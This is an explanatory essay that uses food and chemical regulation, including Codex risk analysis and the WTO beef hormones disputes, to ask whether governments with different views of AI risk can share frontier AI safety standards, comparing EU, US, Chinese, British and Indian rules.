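# Can international AI safety standards survive disagreement over what counts as risk?

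## What it means to disagree about risk

An international safety standard is a written rule or method that several countries adopt together, such as a ceiling on pesticide residue in wheat or a procedure for testing whether a chemical causes cancer. Some standards bind the countries that sign up to them, but many do not. International food standards come mainly from the Codex Alimentarius Commission, a United Nations body known as Codex. Its two purposes, according to its strategic plan for 2026 to 2031, are to protect consumers' health and keep the food trade fair. Governments with very different attitudes to danger have worked together in Codex since the 1960s. Some governments now want common safety standards for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and they too disagree about what the dangers are. Decades of experience with food and chemicals offer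 evidence on whether common standards can survive such disagreement.

Countries want common standards partly for trade. As tariffs between the European Union and the United States fell, negotiators turned to differences in regulation as the next barrier, according to *Transatlantic patterns of risk regulation* (2017), a comparison that the International Risk Governance Council first wrote for the European Parliament. A manufacturer facing two conflicting rules can make two products, make one product to the stricter rule, or leave one of the markets. Common rules also spare companies and agencies duplicate work, as when two governments each demand their own animal study of one chemical. Countries also want common standards because some harm starts abroad. An importing country cannot easily inspect a foreign slaughterhouse, and a country that stops using ozone-depleting chemicals gains little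 if everyone else keeps using them.

A single standard has drawbacks. It settles on one answer, but the IRGC points out that regulators can learn from comparing the results of different standards. Citizens of the stricter country may also fear that a common rule will weaken the one they have.

### Hazard, risk and the choice that follows

FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, publishes definitions for Codex that distinguish hazard from risk, two words people often use interchangeably. A hazard is something that can cause harm, regardless of how likely the harm is. Risk is the chance and severity of that harm under actual conditions of exposure or use. Bleach is a hazard wherever it is kept, but the risk depends on whether a toddler can reach the bottle.

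A risk assessment is a structured evaluation of what harm could occur and how likely it is. Under the Codex Alimentarius Commission's *Working Principles for Risk Analysis*, assessors take four steps. They establish whether a substance can cause harm, how the harm varies with the dose, and how much of the substance people actually take in, then combine these findings into an estimate of the risk, with its uncertainties. Expert groups run jointly by FAO and the World Health Organization do this work for Codex. The governments that make up the Commission then decide how to respond, and the principles make them, rather than the scientists, responsible for resolving how uncertainty should affect the decision.

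That decision requires a judgement about how much risk is tolerable, which laboratory work cannot provide. The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000), the EU executive's main statement on the principle, calls this judgement "an eminently political responsibility". The amount of risk a government will accept is called its level of protection, or its "appropriate level of protection" in trade law.

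Suppose two countries have 50 million people each. Their regulators read the same report on a food additive, and both believe its finding that, at present levels of consumption, the additive gives each person a 1 in 100,000 lifetime chance of cancer, or 500 cases in each country. The first regulator considers this acceptable and leaves the additive alone. In the second country, the legal limit is a lifetime risk of 1 in a million, or 50 cases. If the risk rises in proportion to the dose, the second regulator must cut consumption of the additive to a tenth of its present level.

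The stricter rule prevents 450 cases over a 75-year lifetime, or six a year. If it costs producers $900 million over that period, each avoided case costs $2 million, and if it costs them $9 billion, each costs $20 million. The first regulator might argue that the money would save more lives on the roads. The second might answer that shoppers never chose this risk and get nothing from it. Neither has made a scientific mistake, and another decade of toxicology research would not settle their disagreement.

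### Three disagreements that look alike

Their disagreement is about how much risk is acceptable. Suppose instead that the figure of 1 in 100,000 comes from rats on very high doses, and toxicologists think the true figure for people could be anywhere from zero to 1 in 10,000, so the additive might cause anywhere from no cancers to 5,000. One regulator restricts it because of the rat studies, and the other waits for signs of harm in people. They now disagree about the evidence threshold, meaning how much proof of harm or safety a government requires before it acts. Research can help with this kind of disagreement, since a good study of human consumers might persuade both regulators.

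Now suppose the additive is harmless to people but washes into rivers and kills insects. A regulator whose job is food safety may have no authority to consider insects, while one with a broader mandate may treat them as the main issue. This disagreement is about which harms count, and a more precise cancer estimate would not settle it. Even researchers who try to be comprehensive have to leave some harms out. *Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States* (Hammitt, Wiener and colleagues, 2005) sorted nearly 3,000 risks by whether they threatened ecosystems, human health or human safety, categories that exclude the social, ethical and cultural effects of technology.

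Real disputes mix these together, partly because governments have reasons to argue about science when they really differ about values. The evidence threshold is also mathematically linked to the level of protection. Let p be the probability that a suspected harm is real, L the loss if it is, and C the cost of preventing it. In a simple comparison of expected costs, a regulator should act when p × L > C, or p > C/L. If prevention costs $1 billion and the regulator values the possible loss at $10 billion, it should act when the probability is above 10 percent. A regulator who values the same loss at $100 billion should act above 1 percent. The two will seem to disagree about evidence, even if they accept the same probability and differ only in how much the harm matters to them.

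Science and politics are also harder to separate than the two-country example suggests. Assessors who extrapolate from animals to people usually build in a safety factor, whose size depends on how uncertain the data are. The European Commission treats this as ordinary scientific prudence, distinct from precaution, which it assigns to the officials who decide. But someone has to decide how prudent the assessors should be, and Codex gives that task to the risk managers, who are meant to set a "risk assessment policy" before the scientists begin. Two governments that give their scientists different instructions could therefore receive different estimates from the same data.

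### Precaution and the demand for evidence

Precaution means acting against a possible serious harm before the evidence is conclusive. Arguments about precaution often go wrong because one side defends a weak form of it while the other attacks a strong one.

The best-known weak version of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a UN conference in 1992. It provides that when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. This removes an excuse for inaction without requiring any particular action. Few people object to it. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in a passage that DeSmog reproduces, calls the weak versions "unobjectionable and important" and compares them to buying a smoke detector or buckling a seatbelt.

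Stronger versions move the burden of proof, so that a producer must show a product to be safe before selling it. Many countries already do this for classes of product that they presume to be dangerous. Defenders argue, with good reason, that some harms appear ten or twenty years after exposure, when it is too late to undo, so regulators who wait for deaths have in effect allowed the exposure. It also seems fair for the company that will profit from a product to pay for the studies. The European Commission accepts the reversed burden in particular cases but not as a general rule. It first asks for as complete a scientific evaluation as possible, and it wants any measure to be proportionate, open to review and preceded by an examination of the costs and benefits of acting and of not acting. It says it does not aim for zero risk and accepts that the right response may be to do nothing.

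Under the evidence-first position, a government should demonstrate a real risk, though not with certainty, before it restricts a product. Defenders argue that suspicion is easy to raise about anything, so a regulator who may act on suspicion alone can also shut out a foreign competitor and claim safety as the reason. The Commission acknowledges this danger and gives avoiding "disguised" protectionism as one reason for writing its guidelines.

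They add that protective rules can themselves cause harm. Slides on this literature at the US National Academies list works going back to 1980, including John Graham and Jonathan Wiener's *Risk vs. Risk* (1995). For example, American regulators let processors wash poultry in chlorine to kill salmonella, while the EU restricts the wash and requires checks for salmonella at the source. Both approaches are meant to reduce a risk, but a principle that told regulators to avoid every uncertain risk wouldn't help them choose, because it would count against both.

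Codex leans towards requiring evidence before setting a standard. Under its principles, when there are signs of a health risk but the data are insufficient, the Commission should not write a standard and should consider a softer text, such as a code of practice.

Both positions involve a trade-off between two kinds of error. A regulator can restrict something harmless, which statisticians call a false positive, or clear something harmful, a false negative. With a fixed body of evidence, reducing one error increases the other, and only better evidence reduces both. This is why the amount of evidence the law requires matters so much. The World Trade Organization's treaty on food safety and animal and plant health, the SPS Agreement, lets each member choose its level of protection but also requires scientific support for its rules. Du (2010), in *Standard of Review under the SPS Agreement after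 EC-Hormones II*, reports critics' complaint that the scientific requirement is so strict that it leaves members little real freedom to choose their level of protection.

### Is Europe precautionary and America scientific?

Many people would put Europe and the United States on opposite sides of this argument. Wiener (2014), a law professor at Duke University, quotes Pascal Lamy, who said in 1999, as EU trade commissioner, that Americans allow a product if nobody has proven a risk, whereas Europeans withhold authorisation if there is a chance of one. If that were generally true, a common standard would require a compromise between two fixed philosophies.

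In *The Politics of Precaution*, the political scientist David Vogel (2012) compared five decades of American and European regulation of consumer and environmental risks, including vehicle pollution, beef hormones, genetically modified crops and cosmetics. He found that American rules were usually stricter and more innovative from 1960 to about 1990, but that European rules usually have been since then. For example, the EU banned hormones in beef and milk production, while the United States continued to allow them.

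Vogel gives three reasons in his 2012 essay for The Regulatory Review, *The Politics of Precaution*, which shares the book's title. European voters grew more alarmed about such risks while Americans grew more content. Regulation became a partisan issue in Washington but not in Brussels. American courts and agencies began to ask for more rigorous risk assessment before approving new rules, just as Europe was embracing the precautionary principle. Writing for the London School of Economics, Vogel concludes that Americans lose out to the extent that too little regulation does harm, and Europeans to the extent that too much does, but he does not say which side chose better.

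Vogel chose cases for their importance, so they may not be typical. Hammitt, Wiener and their co-authors tried to find out by sampling. They collected 11,992 entries from every list of risks they could find in the research literature since 1970. After merging duplicates and dropping entries about other regions, they had 2,878 distinct risks and drew 100 at random. Two researchers independently judged whose rules on each risk were stricter in each year from 1970 to 2004. A year scored +1 if Europe was stricter, −1 if the United States was, and 0 for a tie or where they could not tell. They also weighted each score by their confidence in it.

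Over the whole period the average was 0.04 with the weights and −0.02 without them, and neither figure differs statistically from zero. Hammitt and colleagues did see a drift towards Europe after about 1990, but a small one. Between the first five years and the last five, the weighted average rose by 0.06, as much as if three risks in a hundred had switched from stricter American rules to stricter European ones. The individual histories varied a great deal:

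| Pattern, 1970–2004 | Risks out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Equally strict throughout | 33 |
| Europe stricter throughout | 11 |
| United States stricter throughout | 9 |
| Shift towards greater European strictness | 21 |
| Shift towards greater American strictness | 14 |
| Back and forth, or some other pattern | 12 |

Only five of the 21 shifts towards Europe were full reversals of the sort Vogel describes, in which the United States was stricter at the start and Europe was stricter at the end.

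The researchers point out most of their method's weaknesses. They compared rules on paper and ignored enforcement, counted a trivial risk as much as a deadly one, and scored 12 of the 33 "equal" risks as ties because they found no information on them. Vogel has argued that weighting the risks by importance would reveal a larger shift to Europe. Wiener, Swedlow and colleagues (2013) reply in *Better Ways to Study Regulatory Elephants* that tobacco and fine-particle air pollution, arguably the deadliest risks in either study, have had stricter American rules since 1990, though climate change points the other way. When they narrowed their sample to the 80 or so risks that businesses cause, which are the risks Vogel's claim covers, they still found only five reversals. They overstate a little in writing that "almost as many" risks shifted towards America as towards Europe, since the counts were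 14 and 21. But nobody has produced a weighted count that supports Vogel's general claim, and on present evidence the sample is the better guide to regulation as a whole.

The two camps agree on most of the cases they both study. Both find Europe stricter than the United States since 1990 on beef hormones, genetically modified food, chemicals and climate change, and both find European and American drug approval converging. They disagree about mad cow disease. Wiener and colleagues count it as a case of American precaution, because the United States was stricter about British beef and about blood donations that might carry the human form of the disease. Vogel leaves out the blood rules, reasoning that business did not cause that risk.

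The famous cases still matter more to anyone designing a common standard than their share of the sample suggests, because disputes arise where rules diverge, and the IRGC notes that even unusual differences can obstruct trade. But the sample undermines the idea that some parties to those disputes are consistently more cautious than others. Wiener and Rogers (2002), in *Comparing Precaution in the United States and Europe*, had already concluded that a government's caution depends more on the particular risk than on the national system. The US government objected to Europe's caution about hormones but was itself more cautious than Europe about mad cow disease. A country that joins a standard as its most relaxed member may, on another subject or ten years later, ask for permission to adopt stricter rules.

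## How governments differ on AI risk

Governments can be strict about one AI risk and lax about another, just as a country's caution about beef hormones does not reliably predict its caution about mad cow disease. In late 2026 the US government has special procedures for models that are good at hacking, but it opposes a state law against discrimination by algorithms. Chinese regulators want to know how a chatbot answers political questions before the public can use it. The EU regulates both AI discrimination and models' hacking ability, but its main AI law does not cover military systems.

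Governments agree more on how developers should manage AI risks than on which risks they should manage. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares nine frameworks for frontier AI, including six American state bills, the EU's code of practice and the pledges that leading companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul. Under all nine, developers should write a safety framework, assess their models for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks they find and publish at least a summary. The nine differ on which models to cover, which dangers to look for and how large a harm must be before it counts.

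### Which harms count

The EU has the longest list of AI risks. Part of its AI Act, which became law in 2024, bans a few uses of AI, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour. It also imposes duties on "high-risk" uses such as hiring, credit scoring and policing, largely to protect fundamental rights such as equal treatment. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the duties on uses like hiring from August 2026 until as late as December 2027.

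Another part of the Act governs general-purpose models, with the strictest duties for those that carry "systemic risk", meaning a risk from the most capable models that could spread widely and seriously affect public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Almost any kind of harm could fit that definition. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply, narrows the focus. Signatories with such a model must always assess four dangers: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of people, loss of human control over the model, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They must also look for other risks to rights and society, but the Act covers discrimination in hiring or lending mainly through its rules on how AI is used.

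The US government's main document is narrower. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, covers cyber capabilities. Trump ordered agencies to develop a classified test of how well models can hack, coordinate the repair of software flaws and prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. The order does not mention biological weapons, loss of control or discrimination. Other federal work is broader. According to CSIS, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has agreements with five developers to examine their models' national security implications before release.

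American states have gone further than the federal government on AI risk, but mostly for very large harms. The state bills on frontier AI all cover weapons, cyberattacks and serious crimes that an AI system commits with little human control, and most also cover loss of control. According to CSIS, they set the threshold at more than 50 or 100 deaths, depending on the bill, or more than $1 billion in damage. They would not normally cover an AI hiring tool that unfairly rejected 100,000 applicants.

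Colorado has a separate law on discrimination by algorithms. The law firm Pillsbury reports that the Justice Department has intervened in a lawsuit by the AI company xAI challenging the statute. In a December 2025 order, Trump argued that the law might force AI models to give false results. The administration, then, regards the law itself as a source of harm.

China's binding AI rules first address the content that systems produce. Under its 2023 measures, generative AI services offered to the public must uphold "core socialist values" and may not produce material that incites subversion or damages national unity. They must also avoid discrimination by ethnicity, sex, age and other traits. In 2024, China's cybersecurity standards committee issued a technical document that lists 31 risks to test for, beginning with violations of socialist values and then discrimination.

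The committee's AI Safety Governance Framework is broader but not binding. It appeared in September 2024, and a second version followed a year later. It covers hacking, weapons knowledge, job disruption and loss of human control over AI. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025) lists it among the documents in which China has proposed guidelines against loss of control. That paper was written for the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing.

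The conference's next annual report helps show how Chinese specialists rank these dangers, although its writers, mostly from Chinese institutions, say it represents no country's position. In *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) treat criminal misuse, false information and failures in critical systems as the most pressing concerns because these already cause considerable harm. They class effects on jobs and education as slower to develop. They write that the conditions that could trigger catastrophic risks, including loss of control, remain poorly understood, but they want developers to test for dangerous capabilities before deployment.

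Britain narrowed its focus on AI risk in February 2025, when it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute still studies loss of control, so the change affected social harms more than speculative ones.

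India's AI Governance Guidelines, which its technology ministry published in November 2025, also list loss of control as a risk, along with deepfakes, bias and failures of transparency. But they use the term "systemic risk" for disruptions to the AI supply chain, from causes such as market concentration and geopolitical instability. European and Indian negotiators could therefore sign a text on systemic risk with different dangers in mind. India's usage reflects its dependence on foreign models and chips, which makes losing access to them a danger in itself.

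Many developing countries share that concern. In 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution, sponsored by China, on helping countries build their own AI capacity. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh argue that differences in countries' development, governing capacity and priorities have become obstacles to cooperation. Qiao and colleagues examined public information on 24 countries and found that most had institutions in place but were weaker at technical evaluation and at checking compliance. At most seven of the countries (fewer than 30 percent) had stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. A government that is weak at technical evaluation cannot easily assess a frontier model itself, whatever its attitude to risk.

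Governments' lists of AI risks overlap most on misuse. The EU, the United States, China and Britain all name cyberattacks and help with biological weapons, and only the US federal government leaves loss of control out of its main document. The lists diverge on harms from everyday use, but democracies don't all line up against China. EU and Chinese rules on discrimination, for example, are closer to each other than either is to US federal policy. On political content, China requires models to follow the state's values, while a July 2025 US order tells federal agencies to buy only models that meet a test of "ideological neutrality". Both governments care about the politics of a model's answers, but a common standard for them is hard to imagine. Few governments treat job losses as a matter for AI safety rules, though China's framework lists them.

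### What evidence triggers a duty

Governments try to identify risky frontier models before they cause a disaster, but they use different criteria. Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a model has the capabilities that create systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A developer can contest the presumption, and the Commission can designate models below the threshold as posing systemic risk. California's frontier law also counts training operations but sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26, and its main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

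The amount of computation used to train a model is weak evidence of a possible hazard, since models trained with the same amount can differ greatly in ability. But a developer knows the amount before anyone tests the model. The American order uses a more direct measure. The director of the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence service, determines how capable at hacking a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". This is a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability that normally triggers extra safeguards. Under the order, however, developers are only invited to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.

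Chinese regulators focus more on a model's exposure to the public. Under the 2023 measures, a company must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm if its service can shape public opinion or mobilise people. A model that stays inside a laboratory is exempt, however capable it is. The 2024 technical document requires at least 90 percent of a sample of the model's answers to be acceptable.

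A model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations that is exceptionally good at finding software flaws but otherwise unremarkable would face different rules in different places. In the EU, the amount of computation alone would require its developer to notify the Commission and, if the developer has signed the Code, to assess all four dangers the Code covers. California's frontier law would not apply. The NSA could designate the model as covered, but only if the company had chosen to submit it. In China, the company would have to register the model before offering it to the public, and the required tests would focus on its answers about politics and discrimination rather than its hacking skill.

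Britain's AI Security Institute tests models that companies share with it voluntarily. India's AI guidelines rely on existing laws, recommend a risk framework based on evidence of actual harm, and put innovation ahead of caution when other considerations are equal.

New evidence can quickly change a government's position. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could find thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself. The Trump administration, which had until then concentrated on removing AI rules, began to consider reviewing models before release. CSIS quotes Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, describing an order under which models would be "released in the wild after they've been proven safe". This was the strong form of precaution, which puts the burden of proof on the producer. The June order instead rules out any mandatory licence or permit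 for a new model. After Mythos, officials accepted that the danger was real, but the president did not require companies to prove that their models were safe.

### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

A food regulator can state its level of protection as a number, such as a lifetime cancer risk of 1 in a million. Nobody has set such a number for frontier AI. The American state bills specify how large a harm must be to count, but not what probability of that harm is too high. The AI Act requires companies to reduce systemic risks without specifying how much remaining risk is acceptable. Both approaches therefore leave that judgement to whoever applies them.

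Under the EU's Code, the developer defines its own levels of risk, explains which it will accept and why, and sends this to the Commission's AI Office. The Commission can then ask for more safeguards and, since August 2026, fine a developer or have a model withdrawn. In the American federal system, the developer decides whether to release a model, while in China regulators decide before the public gets access.

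The American position is less permissive in practice than the June order suggests. The administration had ruled out permits for new models, but ten days after Trump signed the order, the government issued an export control directive that, according to CSIS, blocked people who were not US citizens from using Mythos and Fable, a related Anthropic model. The administration completed the voluntary framework in August but did not release it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and the text was still secret in mid-October. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system and asks which models it covers and who may read the text. A company that expects to need the government's goodwill may not feel free to decline a voluntary test.

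| Government | Harms at the centre of its AI rules | What triggers action | Who judges the risk acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, manipulation, violations of rights | For models, training above 10^25 operations or designation; for uses, a listed purpose | Developer first, but the Commission can overrule it |
| United States (federal) | Cyberattacks and other national security threats | A secret threshold of hacking ability, for voluntary testing | Developer, subject to export controls |
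| California | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, if they could cause mass casualties or $1 billion in damage | Training above 10^26 operations | Developer, which must publish its approach |
| China | Political content, discrimination, misuse | Offering a service that can influence the public | Regulators, before launch |
| Britain | Weapons, cyberattacks, serious crime | A company's agreement to testing | Developer |
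| India | Deepfakes, bias, supply disruption, loss of control | Mainly breaches of existing law | Courts and existing regulators |

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China held three summits between May and November 2026, and AI came up at each. Information about the results comes from both written statements and officials' remarks to the press.

After Trump's visit to Beijing in May, the Chinese foreign ministry announced that the two leaders had agreed to hold a dialogue between governments on AI. The short statement in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) mentions better governance but no particular danger. US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent was more specific on television, where he spoke of a "protocol" to keep the most powerful models away from "non-state actors" (Malay Mail, 2026). Both governments worry about terrorists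 and criminals, and this may be the easiest risk for two rivals to discuss.

At the September summit in Washington, Xi Jinping urged safeguards to keep AI under human control while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). The White House's fact sheet afterwards, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, to exchange views on "risks and benefits". It also said the two sides had agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Both governments confirmed the channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. This is the firmest commitment of the year, and it did not require either side to accept the other's definition of risk.

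The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump rejected global regulation of AI there and Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to the headline of Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two had agreed on military AI, but his descriptions of the agreement varied. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he first says that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", and later that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. A single drone strike would fall under the first version but perhaps not under the others.

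These details come from a television interview, so it is safest to treat the agreement as one official's account of a conversation. The agreement also concerns military AI, which most civilian frameworks leave out. The AI Act excludes it, as do Qiao and colleagues.

### Rivalry or philosophy?

A sceptic could say that governments adopt whichever view of AI risk suits their industries, so their stated concerns matter little. The United States has the leading developers and wants few rules. The EU has few frontier developers, so foreign companies bear most of the cost of its strict rules on models. China wants to catch up and win customers in developing countries, so it emphasises access to AI and opposes technology controls.

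On 21 May, Trump cancelled the signing of an earlier version of his executive order. *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (binarybreakaway, 2026) quotes him as not wanting to do anything that would "get in the way of that lead". In the interview about military AI, Bessent called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. That same week, the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips.

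Asia Times (2026) reported that before the September summit, Chinese state media and commentators also questioned Washington's motives, arguing that it wanted to talk because it feared losing the AI race. China had by then formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly from the global South. A proposal to keep powerful models from "non-state actors" could look to one of those countries like an agreement between the United States and China to keep the technology to themselves.

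Rivalry does not explain the lists of harms very well, though. California is home to most of the leading American developers, yet it passed a law on catastrophic risk while the federal government was trying to stop states from regulating AI. Industry did influence the law. The governor vetoed a tougher bill in 2024, and legislators removed compulsory outside audits from the one that passed. But a state that cared only about its companies' lead would have passed nothing. Rivalry explains China's content rules even less, since they burden Chinese companies most and do nothing to help them compete abroad. They make sense if the government sees uncontrolled speech as dangerous. The American dispute over discrimination is also domestic, between Colorado and the federal government.

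Chinese concern about catastrophic AI risk is more than a bargaining position for summits. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, called for cooperation on such risks at a security conference in February, and the Communist Party's newspaper, the *People's Daily*, described AI safety as a shared challenge before the May summit. The newsletter aisafetychina, which reported both, cautions that the expert views it collects are not official policy. Still, they suggest that Chinese policymakers hear arguments much like those made in London or San Francisco.

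The history of the June order separates the influence of beliefs about danger from that of competition more clearly than any speech does. The rivalry with China was as intense in March 2026 as in May, so it cannot explain why the administration suddenly took an interest in testing models, but Mythos can. Concern for the American lead does explain much of why the testing ended up voluntary, though. This evidence suggests that governments' beliefs about the dangers shape which harms they name, and that competition weakens the requirements they are willing to impose.

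Competition also affects what governments are willing to show each other. The American test of hacking ability is classified, and Conner asks whether the unpublished framework prevents companies from sharing their models with foreign governments. A European or Chinese regulator who suspected that the American threshold was too high or too low would have no assessment to examine.

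## Stricter national rules backed by a risk assessment

Under the WTO's *Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures* (SPS Agreement), a government that suspects another country's food rule is too strict can demand the reasons for it. The stricter country must explain the rule and have a risk assessment that supports it. A country may still be very cautious about food, provided it can connect its caution to evidence.

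### Three ways to use an international standard

Suppose Codex recommends a limit of 2 micrograms of a veterinary drug per kilogram of beef. A country that copies the limit into its own law "conforms" to the standard under Article 3.2, so other members must presume that its rule is lawful unless a challenger proves otherwise. A second country might adopt the Codex limit for muscle meat but write its own for liver. Its rule is "based on" the standard under Article 3.1, so it is neither presumed lawful nor penalised.

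A third country wants no residue at all. Article 3.3 lets it set a higher level of protection than the standard would achieve, as long as its rule complies with the rest of the treaty. Article 2.2 requires the rule to be based on scientific principles and forbids the government to keep it without sufficient scientific evidence. Article 5.1 requires the government to base the rule on a risk assessment, "as appropriate to the circumstances". Under Article 5.6, the rule may not restrict trade more than the chosen level of protection requires. If a government has too little evidence for an assessment, Article 5.7 lets it act provisionally under separate conditions.

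The third country has to show that the drug poses a risk and that its rule addresses that risk, but it does not have to show that zero is a sensible target. It must also avoid setting arbitrarily different targets for comparable risks in a way that discriminates against foreign producers.

### The ban on hormone-treated beef

The leading test of this bargain was a dispute over hormones in cattle farming. Many North American farmers give their cattle hormones to make them grow faster. The EU began to restrict the practice in 1981, and by 1988 it had banned the use of six hormones to promote growth, along with the sale of meat from treated animals. The ban applied to European farmers as well as to imports. After a contested vote, Codex adopted standards that accept five of the six if farmers follow good veterinary practice. The United States and Canada challenged the EU's ban at the WTO in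 1996.

A WTO panel ruled against the EU in August 1997. It found that no risk assessment supported the ban, that the EU had departed from the Codex standards without justification, and that it treated comparable risks so differently that the ban amounted to discrimination or disguised protection. The EU appealed, and the WTO Appellate Body's *EC Measures Concerning Meat and Meat Products (Hormones)* (1998) upheld the finding on the risk assessment but rejected much of the panel's reasoning.

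| Question | Panel, 1997 | Appellate Body, 1998 |
|---|---|---|
| Must a rule "based on" a standard match it? | Yes | No |
| Who has to make the first case? | The country with the stricter rule | The countries complaining about it |
| Must the risk reach a minimum size? | Apparently yes | No |
| Do risks from careless use of hormones count? | No | Yes, if someone has assessed them |
| Must officials show that they considered the studies? | Yes | No |
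| Was the ban discriminatory or disguised protection? | Yes | No |
| Did a risk assessment support the ban? | No | No |

The panel had treated "based on" and "conform to" as synonyms, which made any stricter rule an exception that a country had to justify. The judges pointed out that the treaty uses the two phrases in different places. A rule that conforms to a standard complies with it, while a rule based on a standard may adopt only some of its elements. The judges also objected that the panel's reading would make Codex standards binding, when governments had adopted them as recommendations. They would not assume that sovereign states had accepted such a heavy obligation without much clearer wording. They called the choice of a higher level of protection an "autonomous right".

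The judges overturned the finding of protectionism for a different reason. They agreed that the EU had not justified banning the hormones while allowing farmers to feed piglets carbadox, a known carcinogen. But the ban also applied to European farmers, and the record showed real public anxiety about hormones and the black market in veterinary drugs, so the judges did not accept that the EU was mainly trying to keep out American and Canadian beef.

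### One cancer in a million women

In February 1997 Dr Lucier, one of the panel's scientific advisers, said that about 110,000 of every million women in Europe and North America will get breast cancer. Perhaps several thousand of those cases, he said, are related to oestrogens from food and other outside sources. He estimated that one would come from eating meat from cattle that farmers had treated as prescribed.

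The panel dismissed this as a statistical range of 0 to 1 in a million and "not a scientifically identified risk". On appeal, the EU objected that the panel was in effect demanding a risk of a certain size. The judges agreed that the treaty does not require this. It defines a food risk assessment as an evaluation of the "potential" for harm, which they took to mean a possibility, and the panel had wrongly substituted "probability". A country may therefore act against a risk of 1 in a million or less. In a footnote, the judges calculated that Lucier's figure would mean up to 371 cancers among the EU's 371 million people. Lucier was speaking of women, so about 190 would be closer, or two to three a year over a 75-year lifetime.

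Under Article 5.1, however, the risk has to be "ascertainable". A country may not base a rule only on what the judges called theoretical uncertainty, which always remains because science can never prove that a substance will never hurt anyone.

This distinction is hard to apply to an estimate whose range starts at zero. In a group of a million women, the number of breast cancers typically varies by about 300 in either direction by chance alone, so no study of beef eaters could detect one additional case. A figure like Lucier's has to come from reasoning about how much hormone stays in the meat, how much reaches the body and what it does there. Because the judges refused to set a minimum size for the risk, such reasoning must be able to make a risk ascertainable even when the additional cases are too few to detect.

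The judges also took a broad view of what an assessment may cover. The panel had excluded whatever scientists cannot measure in a laboratory, but the judges held that the relevant risk includes "risk in human societies as they actually exist". If farmers might inject the wrong dose, that danger counts. An assessment need not reflect majority scientific opinion, because a responsible government may act in good faith on a divergent view from qualified and respected scientists. A government may also rely on an assessment by another country or an international body.

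### Why the ban still lost

The EU won on all these points but lost the case because of what its evidence was about. The results of a risk assessment must reasonably support the rule, and the studies that had examined hormones as growth promoters did not support a ban. These studies, which included a 1982 report for the EU's own scientific committees and two reports by the joint FAO and WHO committee on food additives, concluded that the hormones were safe if farmers followed good practice.

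The evidence of danger concerned hormones in general. In 1987 the International Agency for Research on Cancer, part of the WHO, published monographs on the cancer risks of whole categories of hormones. The judges accepted that these showed "a general risk of cancer", but the agency had not examined the residues that growth promoters leave in meat. The monographs therefore established a hazard without providing the risk assessment that Article 5.1 requires.

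Lucier's estimate did address meat, but he had not derived it from studies of residues in treated cattle. The judges therefore would not let his single opinion outweigh the studies that had examined those residues, and the size of his estimate played no part in their decision. A minority view can support a strict rule, but it has to come from research on the danger in question.

The EU's argument about careless farmers also failed. One conference paper had offered a theoretical framework for studying misuse, but the EU had submitted no investigation of what actually happened on farms or at the border.

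The sixth hormone, melengestrol acetate or MGA, had no Codex standard. The United States and Canada knew of safety studies on it but declined to submit them because they were confidential. The EU argued that MGA mimics progesterone, a natural hormone in a category the cancer agency had covered. The judges wanted evidence of how closely the two are related and how MGA residues affect people who eat them. They found almost none, and the EU lost on MGA as well.

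### A different question for the judges in 2008

The EU kept its ban and started 17 new studies, which its scientific committee reviewed in opinions between 1999 and 2002. In 2003 it permanently banned meat treated with one hormone, oestradiol-17β, and provisionally banned meat treated with the other five. The United States and Canada thought this inadequate and kept their trade sanctions, so the EU brought a case against them. A new panel found that the permanent ban still lacked a proper risk assessment.

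The WTO Appellate Body reversed that finding in *United States* (2008), its report on this second dispute. The panel had consulted six scientists, sometimes following the majority and otherwise the view it thought best supported. The Appellate Body ruled that a panel may not decide whether a government's risk assessment is correct. Instead, the panel should identify the science behind the rule and check that it comes from a respected and qualified source, that the reasoning is objective and coherent, and that the conclusions sufficiently support the rule. The science must meet the standards of its own field, but it may be a minority view. A panel can consult experts for these checks, but it may not ask them whether they would have reached the same conclusion.

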